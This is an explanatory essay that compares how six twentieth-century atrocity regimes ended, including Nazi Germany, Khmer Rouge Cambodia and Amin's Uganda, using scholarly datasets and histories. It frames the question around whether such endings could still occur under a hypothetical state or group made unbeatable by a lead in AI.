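# How the Twentieth Century's Worst Atrocity Regimes Ended, and Which Endings Would Remain Under One AI-Dominant Power

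## What counts as the end of an atrocity regime

An atrocity regime is a government that kills civilians or prisoners on a very large scale as policy, or through policies it keeps up knowing that they kill. Six of the best known from the twentieth century are Nazi Germany, the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia, Idi Amin's Uganda, the Hutu Power government that carried out the Rwandan genocide, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China. A common summary is that foreign armies, the ruler's death or the regime's own blunders ended such regimes, and that revolt from below rarely did. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that one state or group could gain so large a lead in the technology that it outmatched everyone else combined, militarily and economically. No neighbour would be able to invade such an AI-dominant power. Whether mass killing under it could still end depends partly on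 what ended earlier cases, which depends on what counts as an end.

In Uganda, the ruler fell but the killing resumed under a later president. Idi Amin, a general who had seized power in January 1971, lost it on 11 April 1979 to the Tanzanian army and its Ugandan allies. Tufts University's case study *Uganda* calls his overthrow "a change in the patterns of violence against civilians, not an end". Milton Obote, whom Amin had deposed as president, regained office in the 1980 elections and was soon fighting a guerrilla war in which both sides murdered civilians. The case study cites estimates of 100,000 to 500,000 deaths during Obote's second presidency, the same range as for Amin's rule.

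In China, by contrast, most of the deaths in the Cultural Revolution came years before Mao Zedong died, still in power, in September 1976. Mao had launched the campaign in 1966 against supposed enemies inside the Communist Party and in society at large. Walder (2014), in *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971*, coded local histories from 2,213 cities and counties and found that deaths peaked in 1968, with a smaller spike in early 1970. Some killing took place between then and Mao's death. Tufts University lists roughly 1,600 deaths in the razing of the Muslim town of Shadian and close to 10,000 across the country in the unrest of 1976.

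The end of an atrocity regime involves three events that need separate dates: the mass killing stops, the ruler loses power, and a different system of government replaces the regime. In Nazi Germany and Rwanda, all three happened within weeks of one another. In the Soviet Union, they were decades apart. Stalin called off the Great Terror in November 1938 and died in March 1953, and the party he had led governed until 1991.

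The end of the killing is the hardest of the three to date, because violence usually tails off. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021), a dataset of 43 mass killings since 1945, uses a fixed rule. According to Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies*, an atrocity ends in the last year in which one perpetrator killed at least 5,000 civilians, provided that two years below that level follow. If a different perpetrator passes the threshold within those two years, that counts as a new atrocity. The rule suits a study of perpetrators, but it gives Amin's killings an end date even though Ugandans were dying in comparable numbers a few years later.

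A second difficulty is that a pause in the killing can look like an end. The Social Science Research Council's (SSRC) lead essay for a web forum on how genocides end, *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy*, distinguishes killing that ended for good from killing that stopped while the state kept the means to start again. Stalin's and Mao's regimes fit the second description while the two men lived. *How Mass Atrocities End* (De Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic, 2012) calls such gaps "respites" and adopts Meierhenrich's distinction between single genocidal acts, the campaigns that link them, and the regimes that mount campaigns. A campaign can end while the regime behind it stays intact, as happened several times under Stalin.

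### The six cases

The death tolls are less certain than most of the dates, and they do not all measure the same thing. For Nazi Germany, the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* lists six million Jews, around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, around 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles and several smaller groups, for a total of about 12 million people. The historian Raul Hilberg estimated 5.1 million Jewish deaths in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1985).

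In Cambodia, murders are hard to separate from deaths caused by hunger, disease and overwork. Tufts University estimates 650,000 to 1.4 million violent deaths and one to three million deaths from all causes. The range for violent deaths covers 1970 to 1979, so it includes the civil war that the Khmer Rouge won in 1975. The evidence includes population projections, interviews with survivors and a survey that by 1999 had found 20,492 mass graves containing the remains of roughly 1.1 million people.

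Estimates of the death toll in Amin's Uganda are little more than informed guesses. In 1977 the International Commission of Jurists thought a reliable estimate was still impossible, though it reported that many sources believed the toll was well over 100,000. A year later Amnesty International told a US Senate subcommittee that 300,000 had died. A committee of the New York City Bar Association gave a range of 100,000 to 500,000. Tufts University reports all three estimates.

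Estimates of the death toll in Rwanda range from 500,000 to "as many as one million". The lower figure, from the Tufts University case study, covers only Tutsi and amounts to about 77 per cent of the Tutsi living in the country. The higher figure, from the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Rwanda Genocide*, includes people of all groups. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project that counts deaths in conflicts, gives a best estimate of about 760,000 and warns of high uncertainty.

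Walder estimates that the Cultural Revolution killed 1.1 to 1.6 million people. His sources record about 274,000 deaths, but many local histories describe persecution without giving numbers, so he used fuller internal reports and statistical models to estimate what was missing. His estimate excludes the millions who died in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward of 1958. Stalin's row in the table has no single range because famine, executions and deportations are counted separately, and any total depends on which of these it includes.

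| Case | Death toll and source | End of the killing | End of the rule | End of the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany, 1933–1945 | Hilberg: 5.1 million Jews. U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum: 6 million Jews and about 6 million others | May 1945 | 30 April 1945 (Hitler's suicide) | May 1945 |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979 | Tufts University: 650,000 to 1.4 million violent deaths (1970–1979); 1 to 3 million from all causes | January 1979 | January 1979 | January 1979, though it kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations long afterwards |
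| Uganda under Amin, 1971–1979 | Tufts University: 100,000 to 500,000 | No lasting end in 1979; a marked decline only in January 1986, under later rulers | 11 April 1979 | April 1979 |
| Rwanda, April to July 1994 | Tufts University: at least 500,000 Tutsi. U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum: up to 1 million people | July 1994 | July 1994 | July 1994 |
| Soviet Union under Stalin, late 1920s to 1953 | No single range. Walder: death rate per head in the late 1930s well above that of the Cultural Revolution | November 1938 for the Great Terror; March 1953 for good | March 1953 (Stalin's death) | December 1991 |
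| China under Mao, 1949–1976 | Walder: 1.1 to 1.6 million in the Cultural Revolution, famine excluded | 1962 for the famine; mostly by 1971 for the Cultural Revolution, finally in 1976 | September 1976 (Mao's death) | The Communist Party still governs |

### Kinds of ending

Conley and Hazlett sort endings by what became of the perpetrators and their aims. Killing ends *as planned* when the perpetrators have achieved what they wanted from it, often by eliminating a group they saw as a threat. It ends by *defeat* when an armed force, foreign or domestic, drives them from power. In a *strategic shift*, they keep power and pursue the same aims by means other than mass killing. They may do so because the killing has failed or harms them more than it helps, or because opinion among them has changed.

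Other labels describe how or why a ruler loses power. The *ruler's death* ends his rule, but not necessarily the regime or its atrocities. In Rwanda, the assassination of President Juvénal Habyarimana on 6 April 1994 set off the genocide. In a *coup*, members of the regime's own elite or armed forces remove the ruler. In an *internal revolt*, the population or rebels based inside the country try to overthrow the regime. *Self-inflicted collapse* means that the regime's own decisions, such as attacking a stronger neighbour or purging its army, cause its fall.

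These labels describe different aspects of an ending, so one event can carry several of them. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States that December, and in 1945 the two countries' armies met in the middle of Germany. This was a foreign defeat that he had brought on himself. The Khmer Rouge and Amin had likewise attacked the neighbours that overthrew them. Amin's overthrow also involved a Ugandan force, the Uganda National Liberation Front, which fought alongside the Tanzanians. Tufts University describes his removal as a coup but codes it as an international military defeat.

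Obote's second presidency ended in a coup in July 1985, but the violence fell much further when rebels took the country the following January, and Tufts University codes the case as a defeat by insurgents. In Rwanda, the victorious rebels were an army that exiles had founded in Uganda and that had invaded from there in 1990. The dataset classifies them as domestic, though this is debatable. Tufts codes the Cultural Revolution as ending as planned because the central government wound it down in phases, but lists strategic shift as an alternative because the party changed its policies after Mao died. A historian could just as well list Mao's death as the main reason it ended.

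Conley and Hazlett attach a second coding of this sort to nine of their 43 cases. Totals that count each case under only one heading therefore depend partly on which heading is chosen. The overlap also matters when identifying causes. When a regime provoked a war and lost it, its end required both a reckless decision and an opponent strong enough to defeat the regime.

A few endings fit none of these labels. Killing can stop because the victims have escaped. De Waal and colleagues give the example of the Bantu farmers of Somalia's Jubba Valley. The militias that seized their land after 1989 won, but the farmers survived because virtually all of them fled to Kenya. Many later resettled in the United States.

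### Why scholars neglected endings

Research on genocide has covered beginnings much better than endings. When the SSRC opened its forum *How Genocides End*, it observed that scholars had studied origins empirically, while their treatment of endings was "normative and exhortatory", concerned with how genocide ought to end. Bridget Conley-Zilkic, who later built the dataset with Hazlett under the name Conley, traces the shift to asking how genocides actually end to her colleague Alex de Waal's time in the Nuba Mountains of Sudan in the 1990s. She recalls in the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Atrocities Early Warning Q&A* that the Nuba protected themselves there against a genocidal onslaught, contrary to all expectations. She found that most existing work summarized the decline of the violence hastily.

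In their SSRC essay, De Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic criticize the use of the Nazi camps' liberation as the model for how every genocide should end. The main exhibition of the Holocaust museum in Washington, for example, starts visitors in the position of American soldiers entering Dachau. This rescue narrative, they argue, rests on the assumption that attacks on civilians will escalate into genocide unless outsiders step in. That assumption comes from the Holocaust and Rwanda, where extermination mattered to the perpetrators at least as much as their own survival. Elsewhere, governments have mostly killed to achieve some other goal and stopped once they achieved it. The narrative also leads people to draw broad lessons from the few cases in which outsiders acted, and to treat all the others as failures to act. And because it treats rescue as a moral duty, asking what actually stopped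 the killers can seem irrelevant.

Foreign military intervention decisively ended the killing in only three of the nineteen episodes the SSRC surveyed: Nazi Germany, Bangladesh and Cambodia. In all three, the invaders acted more from political self-interest than from humanitarian concern.

The critique also has weaknesses. The SSRC presented its case summaries as exceptionally brief and meant to provoke specialists, and cases are classified inconsistently. The SSRC essay places Tanzania's invasion of Uganda among interventions that had a humanitarian rationale but did not decisively end the violence, while De Waal and colleagues list it among those that did end mass atrocities and deny that ending them was its main motive. There was also a political concern behind the research. *How Mass Atrocities End*, the World Peace Foundation's summary of the project that followed, raises the concern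 that stories of rescue lower the bar for going to war. Still, the critique's main point holds. Foreign armies did stop the killing in Nazi Germany and Cambodia, but not for the reasons given in the rescue narrative, and that narrative does not explain how the killing ended under Stalin and Mao.

The SSRC conceded that little is known about how commanders decide they have killed enough, or about the internal arguments that lead ruling groups to reduce the violence.

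### What each kind of evidence can show

A historian studying a single case can use orders, diaries and troop movements to show which decision led to which, but not whether the killing would have stopped anyway a year later. Counts across many cases show how common each kind of ending was, which helps guard against generalising from the Holocaust alone. However, these counts are only as reliable as their definitions, and every regime they cover existed in a world of rival states.

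Natural experiments can isolate a single cause because chance decides where it occurs. For example, chance can decide whether an assassin's bullet hits or misses. Comparing what followed successful and failed attempts shows what the ruler's death changed by itself, apart from the unrest that led to the attempt. These comparisons usually cover dictators in general, few of whom ran an atrocity regime.

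Of the four, only theoretical argument can deal directly with a situation that has never occurred, such as a government with no rival anywhere. It involves asking what each ending required and whether that requirement would still be met. The conclusions are only as strong as the premises, and no past case can confirm them.

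## Nazi Germany: destroyed by invading armies

Nazi Germany is the clearest case of an atrocity regime ending by defeat. Its army lost the battles of Stalingrad in February 1943 and Kursk that summer, and from then on it retreated. *The Fall of the Third Reich, 1944-45* (Evans, 2008) reports that the vast majority of Germans knew by the middle of 1943 that the war was lost. Yet the fighting and the murder of prisoners and civilians continued for almost two more years.

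In June 1944 the Western Allies landed in Normandy, and more than one and a half million Soviet troops attacked in the centre of the Eastern Front. Hitler had weakened that front by moving men west to meet the expected landings. The Soviet offensive, Operation Bagration, killed or captured 300,000 German soldiers in less than two weeks. Hitler launched his last serious counterattack, the Battle of the Bulge, at the end of 1944 and lost 700 tanks and armoured vehicles that Germany could no longer replace.

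Hitler shot himself on 30 April 1945, with Soviet troops in the centre of Berlin. Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz headed a brief successor government, and Germany surrendered on 8 May. The Allies arrested the last leaders and dissolved the government in late May, which is where the British historian Ian Kershaw ends his book *The End* (2011), according to WordDisk's entry on the book. The regime did not come back. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had tried to create a resistance movement called Werewolf, but Evans found that it had virtually no supporters.

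### Killing until the troops arrived

The SSRC found no lull in Nazi violence. Only the loss of territory in the last two years of the war held it back. The deportations from Hungary, for example, took place when Germany was already losing. Hitler occupied Hungary, his ally, in 1944, partly to secure its oil and partly to seize its large Jewish population, which its leader, Miklós Horthy, had more than once refused to hand over. Adolf Eichmann and the SS, the Nazi Party's armed elite, arrived behind the German troops and sent more than 400,000 Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz, where most of them died.

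A shortage of workers spared some prisoners for a time. The National WWII Museum's *The Nazi Death Marches* recounts that about 107,000 Hungarian Jews left Auschwitz for forced labour in Germany. Daniel Blatman, a historian whose work the museum draws on, calls this policy a "tactical retreat" from the vision of a racial empire. The reprieve was usually short. A third of the camp inmates who built the V-2 rocket died, 20,000 people, compared with about 5,000 killed by the rocket itself.

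In July 1944 Soviet troops reached the Majdanek camp in Poland before the SS could remove the 2,500 prisoners there. An order followed that month to kill any prisoners the guards could not evacuate, according to *The death marches, January-May 1945*, a scholarly article. When the Red Army neared Auschwitz in January 1945, SS officers forced about 60,000 people to walk west through the snow. Guards shot those who fell behind, and around 15,000 Jews died. At Stutthof, near the Baltic coast, guards drove 5,000 prisoners into the sea and shot them in the water. About half of the 50,000 people evacuated from Stutthof died. The guards were still trying to move prisoners by boat when Soviet troops arrived in May.

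Blatman counts nearly 750,000 prisoners on the move from all the camps and 250,000 dead. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, estimates that 200,000 to 250,000 people died on the marches between the summer of 1944 and the end of the war. Evans gives a higher toll, with half of the 715,000 people in the camps at the beginning of 1945 dead by the middle of the year. His count appears to include those who died in overcrowded camps such as Bergen-Belsen, where many of the marches ended.

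Blatman argues that by this stage the SS no longer controlled when the murders happened, because the timing depended on the Allied advance. An approaching army set off the evacuations in which many prisoners died, and the killing ended when the army arrived. Some guards also had a personal reason to keep the prisoners marching. Halina Klein, a survivor, thought the marches gave the SS men a mission that kept them away from the front.

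### Why the state fought on

Germany had sued for peace relatively readily in 1918, but its refusal to do so in 1945 led to heavy German losses. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, cites calculations by the historian Rüdiger Overmans that about 1.23 million German military personnel died in the last four months of the war. That is roughly 300,000 a month, compared with 100,000 a month on the Eastern Front in 1944. According to the website, more than half of the dead belonged to the Volkssturm, a poorly armed militia of men aged 16 to 60. That share is doubtful, since Evans puts the militia's dead at 175,000.

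In *The End*, Kershaw explains Germany's decision to keep fighting partly by terror at home. Evans reports that German courts-martial condemned at least 30,000 servicemen to death and had at least 21,000 of them executed, whereas they had executed 48 in the First World War. Civilian courts sentenced nearly 16,000 people to death, half of them foreign workers. *Why did Germany fight on?*, The Irish Times' review of *The End*, reports that in the last months Nazi loyalists killed deserters, "defeatists" and even people who had only hung out a white flag. By then Hitler's popularity was in what Kershaw calls "free fall", so affection for him cannot explain why civilians stayed quiet.

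Terror accounts less well for the obedience of ministers and generals. To explain that, Kershaw looks at how power was divided. After July 1944 four men ran much of the war effort under Hitler, as Robert Swan (2011) explains in a review of *The End*. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, enforced the troops' loyalty. Goebbels found men for the front and home defence, Martin Bormann controlled civilians through the Nazi Party's regional governors, and Albert Speer kept the arms factories running. Each had his own domain and his own tie to Hitler, and they never combined against him. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry and infrastructure. Speer persuaded local officials to ignore the order, but gave Hitler a vague pledge of loyalty when Hitler confronted him.

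Many commanders had also taken part in the regime's crimes or profited from its rule. Evans writes that Germans fought on partly because they feared Allied retribution, and that some military leaders killed themselves partly because they faced the prospect of a war crimes trial. Of 554 army generals, 53 committed suicide. Kershaw holds the whole power elite responsible, writing in *The End* that Hitler's authority lasted only because others were "unwilling, or unable to challenge it" (quoted in The National's review).

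Kershaw gives most weight to the structure of Hitler's personal rule. Hitler was head of state, commander of the armed forces and leader of the party, and no institution had the standing to overrule him. In 1918, by contrast, the Kaiser's own chief minister had in effect dismissed him. Kershaw calls Hitler's system "charismatic rule", meaning authority based on devotion to one extraordinary leader. HistoryNet quotes his view that the system's structures and habits of mind survived until Hitler's death, long after Hitler's mass appeal had gone.

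Reviewers have criticized parts of this account. Schwarz (2011) finds Kershaw less convincing and less precise on charismatic rule than on the concrete reasons people complied. Swan objects that Kershaw sometimes bases claims about "officers" or "civilians" on one person's words, and that he asserts Speer's importance with little analysis, although the economic historian Adam Tooze has challenged it. The surrender came eight days after Hitler's suicide, which fits Kershaw's thesis. But Berlin was falling at the same time, so the speed of the surrender cannot show how much Hitler's death mattered.

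Kershaw plays down another common explanation, the Allied demand for unconditional surrender, which left German leaders nothing to negotiate for. Hitler's opponents in the army give his view some support, because as late as May 1944, long after the Allies had ruled it out, they still hoped for a negotiated peace that would leave Germany with its 1914 frontiers plus Austria and other territory.

### Why the attempts on Hitler's life failed

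Georg Elser, a carpenter, decided in 1938 to kill Hitler, Hermann Göring and Goebbels in the hope of preventing a war. Hitler spoke every 8 November at the Bürgerbräukeller, a Munich beer hall, which Elser found unguarded. In the summer of 1939 he spent several weeks preparing a pillar there for a time bomb, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Georg Elser and the Assassination Attempt of November 8, 1939*. The war had already begun when Hitler spoke that year. He cut his speech short and left at 21:07, and the bomb exploded 13 minutes later, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The other plot to kill Hitler*. It killed eight people, according to DW, the German broadcaster.

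Customs officers caught Elser that evening near the Swiss border. The Nazis and some members of the military resistance took him for a British agent, but he had acted alone. He was murdered in Dachau on 9 April 1945. Hitler escaped by chance, and statistical studies of assassination use near misses of this kind. However, Elser had no organisation that could have taken power if the bomb had killed Hitler.

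Organised opponents of the regime, by contrast, could not get near Hitler and commanded no troops. The Gestapo, the secret police, had destroyed the Communist and Social Democratic underground groups in the 1930s. In 1942 it broke up the Red Orchestra, a left-wing network that printed leaflets and passed economic information to foreign embassies, and 50 of its members were executed. It also broke up the White Rose, a group of Munich students who publicised the murder of the Jews, and members of that group were executed too.

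Only the army had the means to carry out a coup, and its officers' interest in one depended on Germany's military prospects. Some began planning in the late 1930s because they feared that Hitler's foreign policy would ruin Germany. They shelved the plans during the victories of the early 1940s and returned to them in earnest after the defeats of 1943. Many of the plotters had once supported Nazism, and quite a few had helped carry out its policies against the Jews. The murder of Jews nevertheless outraged some of them. Carl Goerdeler, a former mayor of Leipzig and a leading civilian plotter, condemned the persecution as inhuman while drafting plans for milder discrimination against Jews after Hitler.

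On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg carried a bomb in his briefcase into a meeting at Hitler's headquarters in Rastenburg, East Prussia. He had lost an arm and several fingers in battle, and an orderly interrupted him while he was priming the explosives, so he armed only half of them. He left the case in the room and walked out. The explosion killed four people, but Hitler survived. He was standing behind a heavy wooden table, and the hut's walls gave way and released much of the blast.

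Stauffenberg believed Hitler was dead and flew to Berlin, where his news set off Operation Valkyrie, the plan for a military takeover. Army units moved towards government buildings, but the conspirators had failed to cut the telephone lines from Rastenburg. Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels told wavering commanders in Berlin, Paris and Vienna that Hitler was alive, and Hitler then spoke on the radio. The conspirators had won over relatively few officers. Others felt bound by their oath to Hitler, or feared a repeat of the "stab in the back" myth, which blamed traitors at home for Germany's defeat in the First World War. Some who had wavered now turned against the conspirators.

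Stauffenberg was shot that night at army headquarters. Himmler had up to 5,000 people arrested, and about 1,000 died. The failed coup made another one much harder. The army adopted the raised-arm Hitler salute, officers had to preach party doctrine to their men, and party officials gained almost unlimited control over civilian life. According to Swan's summary of Kershaw, the plot destroyed any remaining chance that the army would overthrow Hitler.

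Evans thinks a successful bomb would probably have led to civil war, with part of the army on one side and the SS, the party and the remaining forces on the other. He argues that it would still have shortened the war and saved millions of lives.

### The halt to the "euthanasia" gassings

Protests by churchmen and families came closer to stopping a killing programme than either bomb did. In 1939 the regime began murdering patients with mental and physical disabilities and called the killings "euthanasia". The central operation, code-named T4, took adults to six gassing centres. By T4's own count, its staff killed 70,273 people there between January 1940 and August 1941, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*. Officials sent families an urn of ashes and a false death certificate, but the killings soon became an open secret.

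On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon. He warned that once the state could kill "unproductive" people, nobody old and frail would be safe. Nazi leaders agreed that this was treason, and the regional party chief wanted him executed. Hitler refused because he feared the bishop's followers would lose enthusiasm for the war, as Stoltzfus and Maier-Katkin recount in *Nazi Responses to Popular Protest in the Reich*. Lifton's *The Nazi Doctors* describes the choice as either imprisoning admired clergymen or ending the programme. Himmler favoured ending it, and on about 24 August Hitler told Karl Brandt, one of its two directors, to stop.

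Some researchers doubt that the protests were decisive. In *The Cessation of Aktion T4*, Knüppel sets out their explanation that T4 stopped because it had just passed the number of people the planners had expected to kill, which was one German in every thousand, or about 70,000. The match is striking, but it does not explain why Galen went unpunished, and the killing that followed suggests that the planners did not consider their work finished. Hitler may well have stopped T4 for both reasons.

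The halt applied only to the centrally run gassings, and the murder of disabled children continued. At Spiegelgrund, a children's killing ward in Vienna, the death toll rose from 30 in late June 1941 to 71 four months later, according to *Response to ‘Non-complicit’*, a scholarly article. In hospitals across the country, doctors and nurses killed adult patients with drug overdoses or starved them. T4-Denkmal's *Decentralised »euthanasia«* puts the number of patients killed this way at about 90,000, more than T4 had gassed. The museum dates the resumption of adult killings to August 1942, but JewishGen reports that the official responsible for the programme in the state of Baden testified that they had never stopped. Experienced T4 staff went on to work at the Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka death camps, where the regime murdered Jews.

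Hitler gave way to protesters on other occasions. In October 1943 several hundred women in the Ruhr city of Witten demonstrated against the use of food rations to enforce evacuation from bombed areas, and a few months later he banned the practice. Earlier that year, Jewish men were held in a building on Berlin's Rosenstrasse, and their non-Jewish wives gathered outside for about a week. The Gestapo repeatedly threatened the women but backed down each time. Historians dispute whether the Gestapo had planned to deport the men.

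Stoltzfus and Maier-Katkin trace these concessions to Hitler's belief that Germany had lost the First World War because of collapse at home. He treated the concessions as temporary and used them to keep the population behind him. The protesters objected to particular policies, not to his rule, and he needed their support, which gave them leverage that most of his victims lacked.

### Would the regime have lasted without the Allied coalition?

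Evans thinks it is futile to ask what would have happened if Hitler had not invaded the Soviet Union or declared war on the United States, or if Britain had made a separate peace. None of this was realistic, he argues, because the Nazis wanted world domination and believed in perpetual war. Germany lacked the resources to fight the British Empire, the Soviet Union and the United States together. It conquered the advanced economies of western Europe and the grain lands of Ukraine, then squandered them through brutal exploitation. On this view, Hitler's overreach followed from the regime's aims, and a more careful Nazi leader would not have avoided it.

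That argument explains why the regime made enemies it could not beat, but it does not show that the regime would have fallen without them. Events inside Germany suggest that it would not have. The underground parties had been crushed, and the officers stopped plotting while Germany was winning. Even in occupied Europe, Evans notes, resistance movements outside Serbia emerged only once it was clear that Germany would not win. Stoltzfus sees Hitler's compromises with the public as part of a strategy to win Germans over so completely that they would keep Nazism going themselves. These compromises make the regime look more durable than terror alone would have made it, though Stoltzfus's evidence cannot show that the strategy would have worked for generations.

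The Nazi regime's greatest internal weakness was its dependence on Hitler. If Kershaw is right that no other authority existed, Hitler's death would have left a dangerous gap even in peacetime. Evans likewise says that belief in Hitler had held the regime together, and that many Germans saw nothing left to fight for once he was dead. But he died during a total defeat, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a succession would have gone in a victorious Germany. The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China both stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died.

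If the regime had survived, its victims would have suffered the consequences long before any successor took power. It kept killing Jews in the territory it still held until Allied troops arrived, so without a defeat the genocide would most likely have continued until almost no Jews were left alive under German rule, as the Nazis planned. The Nazis also regarded Slavs and other groups as racial enemies, and had already killed millions of Soviet prisoners and Polish civilians.

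## Cambodia and Uganda: overthrown by neighbours they had attacked

The Khmer Rouge and Idi Amin each fell to a single poor neighbour, whereas three great powers combined to destroy Nazi Germany. Vietnamese troops took Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, on 7 January 1979, and Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles took Kampala on 11 April. Both regimes had attacked first. They had also spent years killing their own soldiers and officials, and some of those who escaped returned with the invaders.

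### Purges and the exiles they created

The Khmer Rouge had won Cambodia's civil war in April 1975 without much popular support. Tufts University attributes the scale of their violence partly to this weakness, because they were forcing an unwilling population onto collective farms. Their leader, Pol Pot, soon came to suspect his own officials too, particularly those of the Eastern Zone, along the Vietnamese border, who had closer ties to Vietnam's communists than the central leadership did.

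At the end of 1977 a Vietnamese force drove into the Eastern Zone and withdrew after a few weeks. Pol Pot blamed treason for the easterners' failure to stop it, and in May 1978 he sent units from other regions to attack the zone's army and arrest its officers. The zone's party secretary, So Phim, could not believe Pol Pot had ordered this. He set out to appeal to Pol Pot in person and shot himself when soldiers came for him. The troops went on to kill ordinary villagers as well as officials. Estimates of the death toll start at about 100,000. The historian Ben Kiernan, quoted by Tufts University, places the regime's "most horrific slaughter" in its last six months, in the areas bordering Vietnam.

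Some easterners escaped to Vietnam, including Hun Sen, a young officer who crossed in 1977, and Heng Samrin, a division commander who followed in 1978. Both became leaders of the government that Vietnam later installed.

In Uganda, Amin began the purges as soon as he took power in 1971. Many soldiers were Acholi or Langi, peoples he assumed were loyal to his predecessor, Milton Obote. Tufts University reports that 5,000 to 6,000 soldiers and police died in that first round. Amin replaced them mostly with foreigners, and the army grew from 10,000 men to as many as 25,000.

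Another wave of violence came in 1977, when agents of the State Research Centre, Amin's secret police, seized Acholi and Langi men in barracks and government offices. More people fled the country than at any other time under Amin, and many of them joined the rebel groups in exile. *Beyond Idi Amin* (Lowman, 2020) reconstructs this wave from government records, interviews and testimony to official inquiries.

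Parts of the army resisted. One lieutenant colonel sent his Acholi and Langi men on leave so they could escape. The Chui battalion in Gulu, in the north, kept the secret police out of its barracks and fought them on the road in 1978. Another battalion mutinied at Mubende.

Amin had also fallen out with his closest colleagues. His vice-president, Mustafa Adrisi, was popular with the troops. A car crash badly injured Adrisi in April 1978, and he later admitted he had been considering action against Amin at the time. His escort took the crash for an attack and fired on the crowd, and several army units mutinied. Amin then dismissed his finance minister, Moses Ali, after money raised for a Muslim council's headquarters disappeared. Lowman also cites an argument that American sanctions made these splits worse by cutting off the foreign currency Amin had used to buy his soldiers' obedience.

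### From border raids to invasion

Khmer Rouge troops began raiding Vietnamese villages in 1977. Their leaders feared that Vietnam meant to dominate Cambodia, and some wanted to recover the Mekong delta, which Cambodia had lost to Vietnam centuries before. Vietnam had about seven times Cambodia's population and an army with decades of combat experience. This did not deter Pol Pot's government, which claimed in a radio broadcast in May 1978 that two million Cambodians could wipe out the whole of Vietnam if each killed thirty Vietnamese.

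The Vietnamese incursion of late 1977 was meant to stop the raids. In February 1978 Vietnam proposed a ceasefire and a demilitarised strip along the border, and the Khmer Rouge refused. That April their troops killed more than 3,000 people in the Vietnamese village of Ba Chuc. Vietnam's leaders also worried about China, which armed the Khmer Rouge and was increasingly hostile to Vietnam. They decided to replace Pol Pot's government.

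On 2 December 1978 about seventy Cambodian dissidents met near the border and founded a Salvation Front, led by Heng Samrin. Vietnamese radio announced that the Front had been formed in "liberated Cambodian territory". Vietnam invaded on 25 December, and Phnom Penh fell thirteen days later.

Accounts of how the war between Uganda and Tanzania began differ widely. In the usual version, Amin attacked to distract his mutinous soldiers. Lowman also gives a version in which mutineers from the Mbarara barracks fled into Tanzania and loyal troops pursued them. Several Ugandan officers instead blamed Lieutenant Colonel Juma Butabika, who they said sent his battalion across the border after a bar brawl and told Amin only later. The battalions named in the mutiny story stayed fairly loyal during the war, which weakens that story. In every version, though, Amin had lost much of his control over the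 army, and either needed a war to keep it occupied or could not prevent it from starting one.

On 30 October 1978 about 3,000 Ugandan soldiers occupied the Kagera Salient, a strip of Tanzania between the border and the Kagera River. They looted it and killed around 1,500 civilians, and Radio Uganda announced that the river was the new border. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's president, had sheltered Obote since 1971 and never recognised Amin's government. He declared war on 2 November, and by early January his army had driven the Ugandans out.

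At first Nyerere meant to stop there. His commanders then persuaded him to take Mutukula, a town just inside Uganda on high ground that overlooked Kagera. Amin still claimed Kagera, and the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), to which both countries belonged, would not condemn his invasion of it. Nyerere therefore ordered an advance on Masaka and Mbarara, the main towns of southern Uganda. Obote had assured him that capturing them would set off a mass uprising and that Tanzania could leave the war within weeks.

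Both towns fell in late February, but the uprising did not come. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had sent troops to save Amin. At Lukaya, on the road to Kampala, the Tanzanians defeated a combined Libyan and Ugandan force on 10 and 11 March, and the Ugandan army began to fall apart. By then Nyerere doubted that the exiles could take the capital alone. He halted his troops while the exile groups met in the Tanzanian town of Moshi and formed the Uganda National Liberation Front, so that a Ugandan government would be ready to take over. His army then advanced to Kampala.

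### How much the exiles contributed

Exiles fought in both invasions, but the neighbours' troops far outnumbered them, most clearly in Cambodia. Vietnam sent 120,000 to 150,000 soldiers. Counts of the Salvation Front's fighters are unreliable, but even 20,000, a generous estimate, would have been about an eighth of the whole force.

In Uganda, the exiles' share of the invading force depends on which troops are counted. According to *Ugandan Capital Falls to Invaders* (1979), a news digest published two days after the city fell, 5,000 Tanzanians and 3,000 exiles entered Kampala, which would make the exiles more than a third of the force. Other counts put the united exile army at about 2,000 in late March, and only one of its battalions joined the assault, alongside three Tanzanian brigades. There had been only about 1,000 exile fighters when the advance on Masaka was being planned. Tanzania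 had mobilised more than 150,000 men, although most of the 40,000 militiamen among them guarded other borders and sites inside Tanzania.

| | Cambodia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Regime's army | 70,000 to 140,000, depending on the estimate | 20,000 to 25,000, with fewer than 3,000 at the front at any one time |
| Foreign troops fighting for the regime | No foreign combat units | Up to 4,500 Libyans over the whole war, and several hundred Palestinians |
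| Invading army | 120,000 to 150,000 Vietnamese | More than 150,000 Tanzanians mobilised, of whom about 5,000 entered Kampala |
| Exiles with the invaders | Probably no more than 20,000 | About 1,000 early in 1979, rising to 2,000 or 3,000 by April |
| Time from invasion to fall of the capital | 13 days | About 11 weeks from the capture of Mutukula |

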